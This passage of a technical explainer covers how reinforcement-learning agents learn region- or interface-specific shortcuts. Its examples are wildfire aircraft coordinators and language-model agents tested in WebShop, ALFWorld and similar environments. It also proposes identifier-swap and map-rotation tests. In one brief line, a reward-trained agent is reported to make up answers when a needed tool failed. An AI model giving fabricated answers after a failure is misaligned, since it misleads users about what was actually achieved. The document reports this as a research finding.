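Each fire burns on a map of 10 by 10 kilometres. The Palisades scenario is modelled on the California fire of January 2025, while Pyrenees is a hypothetical fire near a small mountain town. The fire starts at a random point within a 4 km² area and burns undetected for an hour in Palisades or half an hour in Pyrenees. The coordinator then directs five seaplanes and five smaller electric aircraft that take off vertically. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025), an earlier study, used two tankers and only the Palisades scenario.

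Every ten minutes, the coordinator gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics. Sixteen of them combine one of four things to protect (urban areas, water sources, highly flammable vegetation or slopes where fire could spread uphill) with one of two ways of tracking the fire and one of two ways of dropping water. The last is to build a line around the fire. Each aircraft then picks its own target according to its tactic. The episode ends when the fire is contained or leaves the map, or after 24 hours.

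The coordinator observes 69 numbers. Three form the scenario identifier, and 34 are coordinates of the fire, the aircraft and the point the fire is heading toward. The rest describe the weather, the time, the distances from the fire to places worth protecting, and how urgently each side of the fire needs attention.

The score for a fire, which Çetinkaya and colleagues call the measure of effectiveness, is

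score = 1 − ¼ × (burnt area + cost + emissions + casualties) − e

Each kind of damage is a fraction of the maximum possible in that region, and e is 1 if the fire leaves the map and 0 otherwise. A contained fire therefore usually scores close to 1, and one that escapes scores 0 or less. The average score over many fires equals the share of fires contained minus the average damage. The reward at each step is the change in this score.

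Çetinkaya and colleagues used PPO to train one coordinator on Palisades, one on Pyrenees and one on both, for 150,000 episodes each. For joint training, they ran half of the parallel simulations in each region throughout. They tested every coordinator on the same 1,000 fires per region. For comparison, they tested random tactics and a fixed heuristic in which the seaplanes protect urban areas and the electric aircraft protect water sources.

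### Results in three regions

The table gives average scores. The third region, Salamis, is a Greek island that none of the coordinators had trained on.

| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Trained on Pyrenees only | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on Palisades only | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Heuristic | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
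| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |
| Trained on one repeated Pyrenees fire | Not reported | −0.069 (0.927 on its training fire) | Not reported |

Scores in Pyrenees are low because most fires there escape no matter what the coordinator does. The Pyrenees-only coordinator contained 15.5 per cent of fires, compared with 5.5 per cent for random tactics.

The last row shows the effect of training with a fixed ignition point. Most of the drop from 0.927 to −0.069 probably reflects how hard the fires are rather than a loss of skill. The Pyrenees-only and joint coordinators also did well on the fixed fire without having trained on it specifically, so it must be easier than most. With varying ignition points, the fixed-fire coordinator beat random tactics by 0.053, while the ordinary Pyrenees-only coordinator beat them by 0.139. Training on one fire therefore reduced the coordinator's advantage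 over random tactics by about 60 per cent.

Çetinkaya and colleagues also tested the coordinators in hotter, drier and windier weather. In Palisades, the joint coordinator's score fell to 0.380 and the heuristic's fell to 0.148, so the coordinator's lead grew. This suggests that the joint coordinator can handle harder fires, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts. The maps, ignition points and wind directions stayed the same, so a coordinator that recognises regions from any of these could still do so.

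### Why did training on hard fires transfer better?

The Pyrenees-only coordinator did well in Palisades, but the Palisades-only coordinator did worse than the heuristic in Pyrenees. On the scale introduced earlier, where the heuristic scores 0 and the region's own specialist scores 1, they scored 0.76 and −0.24 respectively. The Pyrenees-only coordinator's shortfall against the Palisades specialist is small but statistically significant (p = 0.0012), although one passage of the study describes it as not significant.

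Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades is too forgiving. Random tactics contain 87.9 per cent of the fires there, so better tactics earn more reward in only a few episodes. Other studies have found similar asymmetries. In *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022), agents trained in a noisy simulation of a laser system also did well with less noise, while agents trained with little noise did worse when the noise increased. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) found that practice on hard levels often helped with easy levels more than practice on easy levels helped with hard ones.

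However, the containment rates do not fully fit this explanation. Compared with random tactics, training raised the containment rate by 10.2 percentage points in Palisades and 10.0 in Pyrenees, so about the same share of fires depended on good tactics in both regions. The Palisades-only coordinator also scored slightly below random tactics in Salamis. If it had simply learned too little, it should have scored at least as well as they did. Its low score suggests that it learned habits that suit Palisades but do harm elsewhere, as a scenario-specific shortcut would.

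Training an agent on the hardest available scenario does not guarantee that it will learn a general strategy, and can also teach it the wrong habits. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in spaces at four different angles, one after another. Agents that started with parallel parking, the hardest kind, later did worse at the easier kinds than agents that started with perpendicular parking. Parallel parking was hard partly because a flawed reward penalised the car for facing one way in a space where either direction should have been acceptable.

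### The order of training

Çetinkaya and colleagues also trained two coordinators on the regions one after the other, with the same total number of episodes.

| Training order | Palisades | Pyrenees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions throughout | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.495 |
| 25,000 episodes in Palisades, then 125,000 in Pyrenees | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.482 |
| 75,000 episodes in Palisades, then 75,000 in Pyrenees | 0.941 | −0.006 | 0.467 |

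The coordinator that spent half its training in each region scored 0.941 in Palisades, almost the same as the coordinator that never trained there, which scored 0.943. The 75,000 training episodes in Palisades therefore had no visible benefit. Çetinkaya and colleagues think the coordinator trained in both regions may have partly forgotten the first while learning the second.

Nolle and colleagues observed such forgetting directly. When PPO agents moved on to a new parking angle, their success rate on the previous one fell sharply, and by the end of training their success rate on earlier angles was on average 90 percentage points lower than just after practising them. When the researchers instead picked an angle at random for each episode, the agents did about as well as agents that were each trained on a single angle. In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), language models trained on one family of puzzles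 after another also lost accuracy on earlier families, by an amount that depended on the order.

A strategy that worked equally well in both regions should survive further training in either, so if the coordinator did forget, some of what it had learned in Palisades was specific to Palisades. That could be a shortcut or legitimate adaptation to the region.

The low Pyrenees score in the even split may be partly due to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the 150,000 episodes, so training in Pyrenees began at half the initial rate. Both sequences also started with Palisades, so they do not show what would happen if Pyrenees came first.

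### Does the joint coordinator have a general strategy?

The Salamis result is the best evidence that it does. The joint coordinator scored 0.824 there, well above the heuristic's 0.588. An agent that had only memorised what to do at particular places on two maps would probably have done much worse.

But the Pyrenees-only coordinator scored 0.785, which is more than four fifths of the way from the heuristic to the joint coordinator. If the joint coordinator has one routine for Palisades and another for Pyrenees, and uses its Pyrenees routine on any other map, it would score about 0.785 in Salamis. The remaining 0.039 could be due to chance differences between training runs.

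The coordinator can recognise a region from its identifier. Coordinates may also reveal the region, because each region's fires start within a small part of the map. The wind direction alone is also enough, since the ranges for Palisades (330° to 60°) and Pyrenees (270° to 330°) share only 330°.

### The identifier slot for an unseen region

The identifier has three slots, one of which is presumably for Salamis. That slot was always 0 in training, so the network never learned what to do with it. Each unit j in the network's first layer calculates a weighted sum of the inputs,

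zⱼ = bⱼ + Σ over inputs k of wⱼₖxₖ

where xₖ is an input, wⱼₖ is its weight and bⱼ is a constant. Training changes each weight in proportion to

∂L/∂wⱼₖ = (∂L/∂zⱼ) × xₖ

where L is the error that training tries to reduce. If xₖ is always 0, this expression is always 0 too, and the weight keeps the random value it had before training. Setting the Salamis slot to 1 therefore adds a random number to each of the 512 units in the first layer. It also removes the learned contribution of whichever slot was active in training.

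The same problem affects the coordinators trained on one region. For the Palisades-only coordinator, the Palisades slot was always 1, so that slot's weights acted as part of the constant bⱼ. Moving to Pyrenees replaces them with random weights. This change in the input could explain some of the coordinator's failure in Pyrenees, although the Pyrenees-only coordinator performed well in Palisades despite the same kind of change.

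Experiments with other kinds of network, trained on correct answers rather than rewards, show that depending on an identifier can hurt performance. Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, trained networks to infer from three examples how a row of coloured cells should change. They left out each of 14 types of change in turn, using five seeds each time. With an identifier for the type of change, the networks solved 97.0 per cent of problems of familiar types but only 0.3 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Without it, they solved 64.7 and 9.1 per cent respectively. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one and found that the model depended strictly on the correct identifier.

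The developer could check the wildfire coordinators without any new training. The developer would run the joint coordinator on the same 1,000 Salamis fires four times, first with the Salamis slot set to 1, then the Palisades slot, then the Pyrenees slot, and then no slot. If the score is about the same each time, the untrained weights do not matter much. The developer would also run the Palisades-only coordinator in Pyrenees with its usual Palisades identifier. If it still fails, the cause is something other than the unfamiliar slot.

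### Swapping the identifier

The next test gives the joint coordinator the wrong identifier in each of its two training regions. If the identifier selects a separate routine, the Palisades identifier should lower the joint coordinator's score in Pyrenees from 0.018 towards −0.113, the Palisades-only coordinator's score there. The Pyrenees identifier should lower its score in Palisades from 0.973 towards 0.943, the Pyrenees-only coordinator's score there.

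A thousand shared fires are enough to detect either change. When the study compared the joint coordinator with the one from the other region, the 95 per cent interval extended about 0.016 either side of the difference in Palisades and 0.023 in Pyrenees. The expected drop in Pyrenees is 0.131, so the result should be much clearer than in Palisades.

As a control, the developer can use the Salamis identifier in both training regions, since it is unfamiliar but does not refer to the other region. If it lowers the score in Pyrenees as much as the Palisades identifier does, the drop may be due to the unusual input alone.

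The developer should also compare tactics, which requires no new fires. They can feed the coordinator recorded observations from a Pyrenees fire, change only the identifier, and check whether the coordinator's tactic probabilities move towards those of the Palisades-only coordinator.

Some response to the identifier may be legitimate. The score divides casualties by the population of the region, which is 300,000 in Palisades and 10,000 in Pyrenees. One death therefore lowers the score 30 times as much in Pyrenees. The coordinator's inputs do not include the population, so the identifier is its most direct evidence of how much each death counts. Retraining the coordinator without the identifier would show whether it can do as well, although it could still recognise the region from the wind.

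### Rotating the map

To test the wind direction without changing the fire, the developer can rotate the whole Pyrenees scenario by 90°, including the terrain, water, airports, ignition points and wind. Rotating it in the direction of increasing angles changes the wind range from 270°–330° to 0°–60°, which lies entirely within the Palisades range. A coordinator that recognises regions by their wind should then mistake the rotated Pyrenees for Palisades.

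The task itself is unchanged. As long as the simulated fire does not depend on compass directions in some other way, it spreads exactly as before relative to the land. The tactics refer to what an aircraft should protect, so the best tactics are also the same. A coordinator with a general strategy should satisfy

π(a | s) = π(a | ρ(s))

where s is the original observation and ρ(s) is the observation after the rotation. This is an example of metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output should change when its input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning. It is convenient here because nobody needs to know the best tactic for a fire, only that it should be the same after the rotation.

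All the inputs have to rotate together. On a map scaled from 0 to 1, a clockwise quarter turn moves a point at (x, y) to (y, 1 − x), so the northernmost point of the fire becomes the easternmost. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Wildfire Size Using Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) similarly rotated simulated fires to create more training data, and converted the rotated winds back to fixed north–south and east–west directions. A mirror image is a useful second version of the test. Sliding the fire across the map would be less suitable, because it would change the distance to the edge and so how easily the fire escapes.

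A coordinator may also do worse on a rotated map because it has never encountered that orientation. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), an ordinary network became less accurate at unfamiliar orientations in a pushing task, while one designed to treat all orientations alike did not. The Pyrenees-only coordinator is a control because it has no Palisades routine to switch to. If, in an invented example, rotation lowered its score from 0.017 to −0.020 and the joint coordinator's from 0.018 to −0.100, unfamiliarity would account for about 0.037 of the joint coordinator's 0.118 drop. The remaining 0.081 could come from mistaking the region for Palisades.

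If only the identifier or the wind is changed, the coordinator could still use the other to recognise the scenario, as with the redundant cues in the maze. The developer should therefore also change both at once by running the rotated Pyrenees with the Palisades identifier. Coordinates could still be a third cue, because a quarter turn changes them but does not make them match those of Palisades. To check this, the developer could train new coordinators that receive positions relative to the centre of the fire, along with the distance from the fire to each edge of the map.

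### Holding out each region and repeating the training

Çetinkaya and colleagues held out only one region, Salamis, from joint training. Salamis is harder than Palisades and easier than Pyrenees, so holding out a different region could have led to a different conclusion. Gopakumar and Pannozzo (2026) acknowledge a similar limitation in *WildfireSpreadBench*, where they compare models that predict where fires will spread. They tested the models only on 2021, the easiest of the four years in their data.

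With three regions, the developer can train on each pair and test on the third. Training on Palisades and Salamis and testing in Pyrenees would be the most informative. If that coordinator does no better than random tactics, the joint coordinator's success in Salamis may have depended mainly on its experience in Pyrenees. These runs should leave out the identifier so that the held-out region does not activate untrained weights. A coordinator trained only on Salamis is also needed to show how well a coordinator can do there. The evidence would still cover only three regions, however many fires the developer simulated in each.

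The study reports one trained coordinator per setting. Its statistical tests compare coordinators over 1,000 fires, which accounts for chance differences in ignition and weather but not in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that equally skilled agents could have opposite preferences because of their seed alone. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four robot policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts.

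Variation between runs matters most for small differences. Across Palisades and Pyrenees together, the joint coordinator beat the Pyrenees-only one by 0.015 (p = 0.033). Suppose, for illustration, that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028, almost twice the observed difference. A difference of 0.015 would be twice its standard error only with about 14 runs of each coordinator. The Palisades-only coordinator's deficit of 0.131 in Pyrenees is much less likely to be due to chance.

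No fixed number of runs is always enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if a small number of runs differ greatly from the rest. Ten seeds for each of the three single regions and three pairs would require 60 training runs, or 9 million simulated fires, which is ten times as much training as the study's six coordinators needed. The identifier and rotation tests need far less computation because they use existing coordinators, so it makes sense to run them first.

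### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a general strategy with a shortcut in which the coordinator recognises the region and selects a routine for it. The shortcut's scores are estimates based on the single-region coordinators, not results of these tests.

| Test | General strategy | Separate routine for each region |
|---|---|---|
| Pyrenees with the Palisades identifier | Score stays near 0.018 | Score falls towards −0.113 if the identifier selects the routine |
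| Palisades with the Pyrenees identifier | Score stays near 0.973 | Score falls towards 0.943 if the identifier selects the routine |
| Pyrenees rotated by a quarter turn | Score and tactics stay about the same | Score falls towards −0.113 if wind direction selects the routine |
| Rotated Pyrenees with the Palisades identifier | Score and tactics stay about the same | Score falls towards −0.113 if the two cues together select the routine |
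| Each region held out in turn | Beats the heuristic and approaches the specialist in all three | Does well only where one of its routines happens to fit |
| Same tests on ten seeds | Most or all coordinators pass | Many coordinators fail, possibly by relying on different cues |

The results may well fall between the two columns. For instance, the Palisades identifier might lower the score in Pyrenees to −0.048, halfway to the Palisades-only coordinator's score. The coordinator might then be using the wrong routine for about half of the fires, or making a few wrong decisions in most of them. Comparing its tactics fire by fire would show which.

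## Do language-model agents carry what they learn to new environments?

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights. A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text, so it can often complete some tasks in an environment where it has never practised. Reinforcement learning in one environment can improve or worsen its performance in others. The natural baseline for its score in a held-out environment is therefore the same model's score before reinforcement learning, not the score of random actions.

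The held-out environments in these studies also differ more from the training environments than a new maze or fire region differs from those used in training. An agent that trains in a web shop and then has to tidy a kitchen faces new rules, observations and actions at once.

### Learning from groups of attempts

A language-model agent reads its task and each observation as text. It usually writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search query or "open fridge". The environment returns more text, and this continues for several turns until the task ends and the agent receives a reward.

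Developers often train such agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward Rᵢ of each attempt with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. Training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed attempt less likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from the original model.

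Like PPO, GRPO reinforces a shortcut as much as a general strategy if both succeed. Once all eight attempts at a task succeed, every A is zero and its rewards no longer change the agent.

### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used five environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld involves household chores, and BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds. They trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five, with eight attempts at each task. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100.

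| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
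| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Across both models, training raised scores in the training environment by 15 to 79 points. The average change in the other four environments ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points, with a mean of about 3.4 for the 7B model and 3.3 for the 3B model.

The agents generalised much better within an environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. But the harder tasks used the same shop and the same two actions, so a shortcut tied to the shop's interface would have worked on them too.

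Some skills carried over. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, and an example suggests why. The untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained one searched for the key details. Skills carried over less well to ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules about valid actions and unhelpful feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives an agent little help in correcting bad habits.

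### Did a list of valid actions cause the drop?

The largest loss came after BabyAI training, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. In the other three environments, BabyAI training raised the model's scores by an average of 1.8 points. Xi and colleagues propose that the agent had come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI showed it at every turn, which WebShop does not provide.

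Their results for the 3B model are a reason to doubt this explanation. It saw the same lists in BabyAI, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. If the lists cause a general dependence, it is unclear why WebShop scores moved in opposite directions.

Two students tested the explanation more directly for a university course report. They trained the 3B model in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 0.273 in BabyAI, the agent trained with lists scored 0.321, and the agent trained without them scored 0.323. In ALFWorld all three scored 0.013, or about one success in 80 tasks.

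The students then withheld the list in BabyAI during testing. The agent trained with lists lost 0.048 and the one trained without them lost 0.042, so training with lists had not made the agent noticeably more dependent on them. Adding lists to ALFWorld did not help either agent.

However, this student report had only one training run per condition, and it does not cover the 7B model in WebShop, the case that prompted the explanation. An ALFWorld score of 0.013 has almost no room to fall, so the test could not have detected harm from the lists there. The agents also improved by only 0.05 in BabyAI, compared with 25 points out of 100 for Xi and colleagues' 3B model, so they had less opportunity to form habits.

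The students suggest that the agents had learned to go straight to a visible object and act on it, which works in BabyAI but not in longer tasks. In one ALFWorld episode, an agent had to heat an apple. It found no apple in the fridge, picked up a potato and repeatedly tried to heat or cool the potato.

### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. The agents usually kept most of what they had learned first. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, down only 0.2 from before the second training. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there. Agents forgot more in some pairs, such as when training in SearchQA after TextCraft lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6.

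But training in a second environment hardly improved performance in new ones. Averaged over the 20 pairs, scores in the three remaining environments were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. Results for individual pairs ranged from a loss of 4.9 points after ALFWorld and then WebShop to a gain of 15.1 after ALFWorld and then SearchQA.

The order of training also mattered. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues think starting with BabyAI helped because its more detailed feedback makes it easier to begin with.

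Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, either in sequence or on a random mixture of tasks, and the two methods gave similar scores. They held out no environment for testing in these runs, so the high scores do not show whether the agents learned a general strategy.

### Which training environments do the least harm elsewhere?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for features of a training environment that protect an agent's performance in other environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and SciWorld (similar to ALFWorld but set in a laboratory).

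The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers could not have detected a drop in performance there. They therefore prepared two starting models, and briefly trained the first with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second also learned from example episodes in SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers then trained both models with GRPO in one environment at a time, using three seeds.

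The table shows the results for the second starting model. Changes are in percentage points, and every failed episode counts as 50 steps in the episode lengths.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Average episode length | Change in own environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
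| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 of Liu and colleagues' held-out success rates fell, whereas most of Xi and colleagues' agents improved in new environments. The two studies used different models and training settings. Liu and colleagues' starting model had also already been trained in three of the four environments, so its success rates may have had more room to fall.

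Liu and colleagues identify two features of training environments that help protect an agent's performance in other environments. These are state information richness, which they measure by observation length, and planning complexity, which they measure by episode length. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which have both long observations and long episodes, did the least harm. Resemblance between environments was less important. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of SciWorld tasks after training in Sokoban and 10 per cent after training in ALFWorld, although ALFWorld's chores are much more like SciWorld's tasks.

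Four environments are too few to establish that these features cause the difference. The starting model failed most tasks, so episode lengths largely reflect how often it failed rather than how much planning a solution takes. The losses may also depend on how much the agent learned, since ALFWorld training produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Liu and colleagues checked this by training the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained about 68 points. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points but remained below the ALFWorld agent's 6.7, so the amount learned probably doesn't fully explain the difference in losses.

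Forgetting can also lower an agent's score in a held-out environment, even if the agent hasn't learned a shortcut. After Sokoban training, the first starting model's success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, while the second's fell only from 38.3 to 34.0. The example episodes seem to have protected the second model's WebShop skills. The example episodes did not include Sokoban, and after WebShop training the second model's success rate there fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent, while the first's stayed at about 13.

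### Irrelevant text and step-by-step reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested one of the two features directly by lengthening the observations in about half of the training episodes. They added text irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall, and left the tasks, actions and rewards unchanged. They wanted the agent to search for the relevant information instead of relying on patterns specific to that environment.

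Eleven of the 15 held-out success rates rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest increase was in WebShop after Sokoban training, from 15.0 to 24.8 per cent. Success rates in the training environments changed by at most four percentage points. Too much added text made tasks hard to learn, so the researchers recommend increasing the amount until performance in the training environment starts to fall.

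If the added text comes from the test environment, that environment is no longer fully held out. For example, one of the researchers' suggestions for ALFWorld is to describe a monitor showing a random WebShop page. An agent trained that way would have seen WebShop pages before being tested on WebShop.

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that wrote only their actions, without reasoning first. Starting from the first model, the agent trained in ALFWorld without reasoning succeeded in 77 per cent of tasks there, slightly more than the 73 per cent for the agent that reasoned. But in WebShop its success rate was 0.8 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for the agent that reasoned. Starting from the second model, the WebShop rates were 1.0 per cent without reasoning and 30.5 per cent with it.

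The researchers infer that reasoning step by step makes agents less likely to learn shallow rules that fit only the training environment. The results are consistent with that, but the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, which could lower their scores in an unfamiliar environment whatever they had learned. Letting them reason during the test would help separate the two effects. Reasoning also didn't always help, since three of the five agents scored higher in Sokoban without it.

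### Renaming the tools

A new environment changes both the task and the interface. The renaming test described earlier changes only the interface, so it is better at detecting habits tied to particular tool names. Gu and colleagues ran the renaming test in 16 environments on agents that had learned from recorded episodes rather than rewards.

The agents' errors show that some had memorised action names. When the researchers renamed WebShop's "click" action to "press", one agent kept writing "click" even though the environment's instructions allowed only the new names. Untrained models almost never used the old names.

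Comparing a model before and after training under each set of names shows how much of its improvement depends on the names. The table gives this comparison for Qwen3-8B in SciWorld.

| | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| After training | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Improvement | 26.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 |

More than half of the improvement disappeared when the names changed. In WebShop, however, the same model improved by 75.7 points with the original names, 67.1 with synonyms and 70.1 with symbols. Learning from recorded episodes therefore does not always make a model depend strongly on names, even in WebShop, where AgentLM's score fell sharply.

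Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both the old and the new one work. If it uses the old name n times and the new name m times in a task, its preference is (n + 1) / (m + 1). Their measure, interface reliance, is the geometric mean of these preferences over all tasks. For example, an agent that uses the old name nine times and the new one once in the first task has a preference of 10 / 2 = 5. If it uses each name four times in the second task, its preference there is 1, and its interface reliance over the two tasks is √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.2. The researchers ran every test twice, swapping the order in which the names appeared.

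In ALFWorld, two AgentLM models had values of 9.9 and 15.5, while untrained models were close to 1. In WebShop, the same two models had values of 0.9 and 1.0, although renaming the tools had reduced AgentLM scores there to almost nothing. An agent with a value near 1 may therefore still depend on the old tool names.

An agent's dependence on the original names can also change during training. As Qwen3-8B learned a database task, its score with the original names rose while its scores with new names first fell and later recovered. A developer who chose a checkpoint only by its score with the original names could pick one that depends heavily on them. A later section covers Cross-Interface Policy Regularization, a training method intended to reduce this dependence.

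### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on the same tasks. Both agents were Qwen2.5-7B models with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, which could, for example, find a phone number or calculate a ticket price. They trained one agent on example solutions and the other with GRPO, using a reward of up to 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. They replaced place names with random strings so that neither agent could answer from memory.

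The table shows the percentage of questions the final agents answered correctly after several changes. The two name changes affect only the tool that calculates adult ticket prices.

| Change | Trained on examples | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonyms in the tool's name | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| An extra "1" in the tool's name | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Vaguer or more colloquial questions | 78.3 | 74.8 |
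| Irrelevant background in the questions | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The agent trained with rewards handled the extra "1" much better than the other agent did, but irrelevant background lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the other agent. Reinforcement learning reduced one kind of dependence but did not make the agent more robust in general.

Both agents often failed when Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which the tools had to be used. In training, for example, the agents used a place's name to find its coordinates, then used the coordinates to find its phone number. The altered tools supported only the opposite direction, and although the descriptions explained the new order, both agents often tried to follow the old one. This resembles memorising a sequence of actions in a game, except that the agents repeat the order of the tools rather than exact moves.

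When a tool returned an error message that said to use another tool, the agent trained with rewards usually switched, while the one trained on examples often continued as if the first tool had worked. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, both agents usually gave an answer anyway, though the one trained with rewards often acknowledged the failure before making up an answer. Every training question had had an answer, and the reward had never favoured admitting that a task was impossible.

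### Training on a hundred games

Training on many environments may teach more transferable skills than training on one or two. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games shown as grids of text symbols. The model's accuracy on 3,100 reasoning problems from a separate collection rose from 56.0 per cent before training to 63.5 per cent after.

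Training with the same method on mathematical problems raised accuracy to 62.3 per cent, and training on programming problems raised it to 59.0 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practising reasoning of any kind rather than from the games. The test problems required a single answer instead of a series of actions, so they do not show whether the agent could handle a new interactive environment. Further tests on competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

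### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests agents in interactive games that they must work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the games reward learning during play, efficient exploration and the ability to set goals when the objective is unclear. A memorised solution to one game should help little in the next.

Frontier models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent in one adapted to the model's provider. The model also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

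In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already roughly tripled when OpenAI enabled these features (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

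Comparing the setups works like an ablation of the agent's memory. GPT-6 Astra scores 37.2 points higher in the adapted setup, so much of its success depends on information that the standard setup discards. A low score in the standard setup is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot learn unfamiliar games. The adapted setup changes two things at once, so the gap does not show how much each contributes.

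The gap between the two scores also does not show whether the model relies on shortcuts. An agent with a sound strategy would score lower too if it kept losing its earlier reasoning, and a habit that suits ARC-AGI-3's games in general could raise both scores. The score of 99.9 per cent is strong evidence that the model can work out new games of this kind, but the games share an interface and a style of design. A tester could check for habits that depend on these shared features by changing a game's colours, symbols or controls, keeping its rules the same, and running both versions in the same setup.

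## Which changes to the training scenarios remove shortcuts?

A shortcut survives training because it earns as much or nearly as much reward as a general strategy. Once training contains enough levels where the shortcut fails, the general strategy earns more. The developer therefore has to find or create such levels and make them common enough to affect what the agent learns.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

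Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the shortcut loses an average return of c on each of these and nothing on the others. Dropping the shortcut then raises its average training return by

gain = α × c.

In the red and blue maze, c is 1 and the distinguishing levels are the crossed mazes, where wall colour points the wrong way. The last column of the table shows the expected number of crossed mazes in a batch of 256 levels, the batch size Abdel Sadek and colleagues used.

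| Share of crossed mazes | Score of "red means left" | Gain from dropping it | Crossed mazes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26 |
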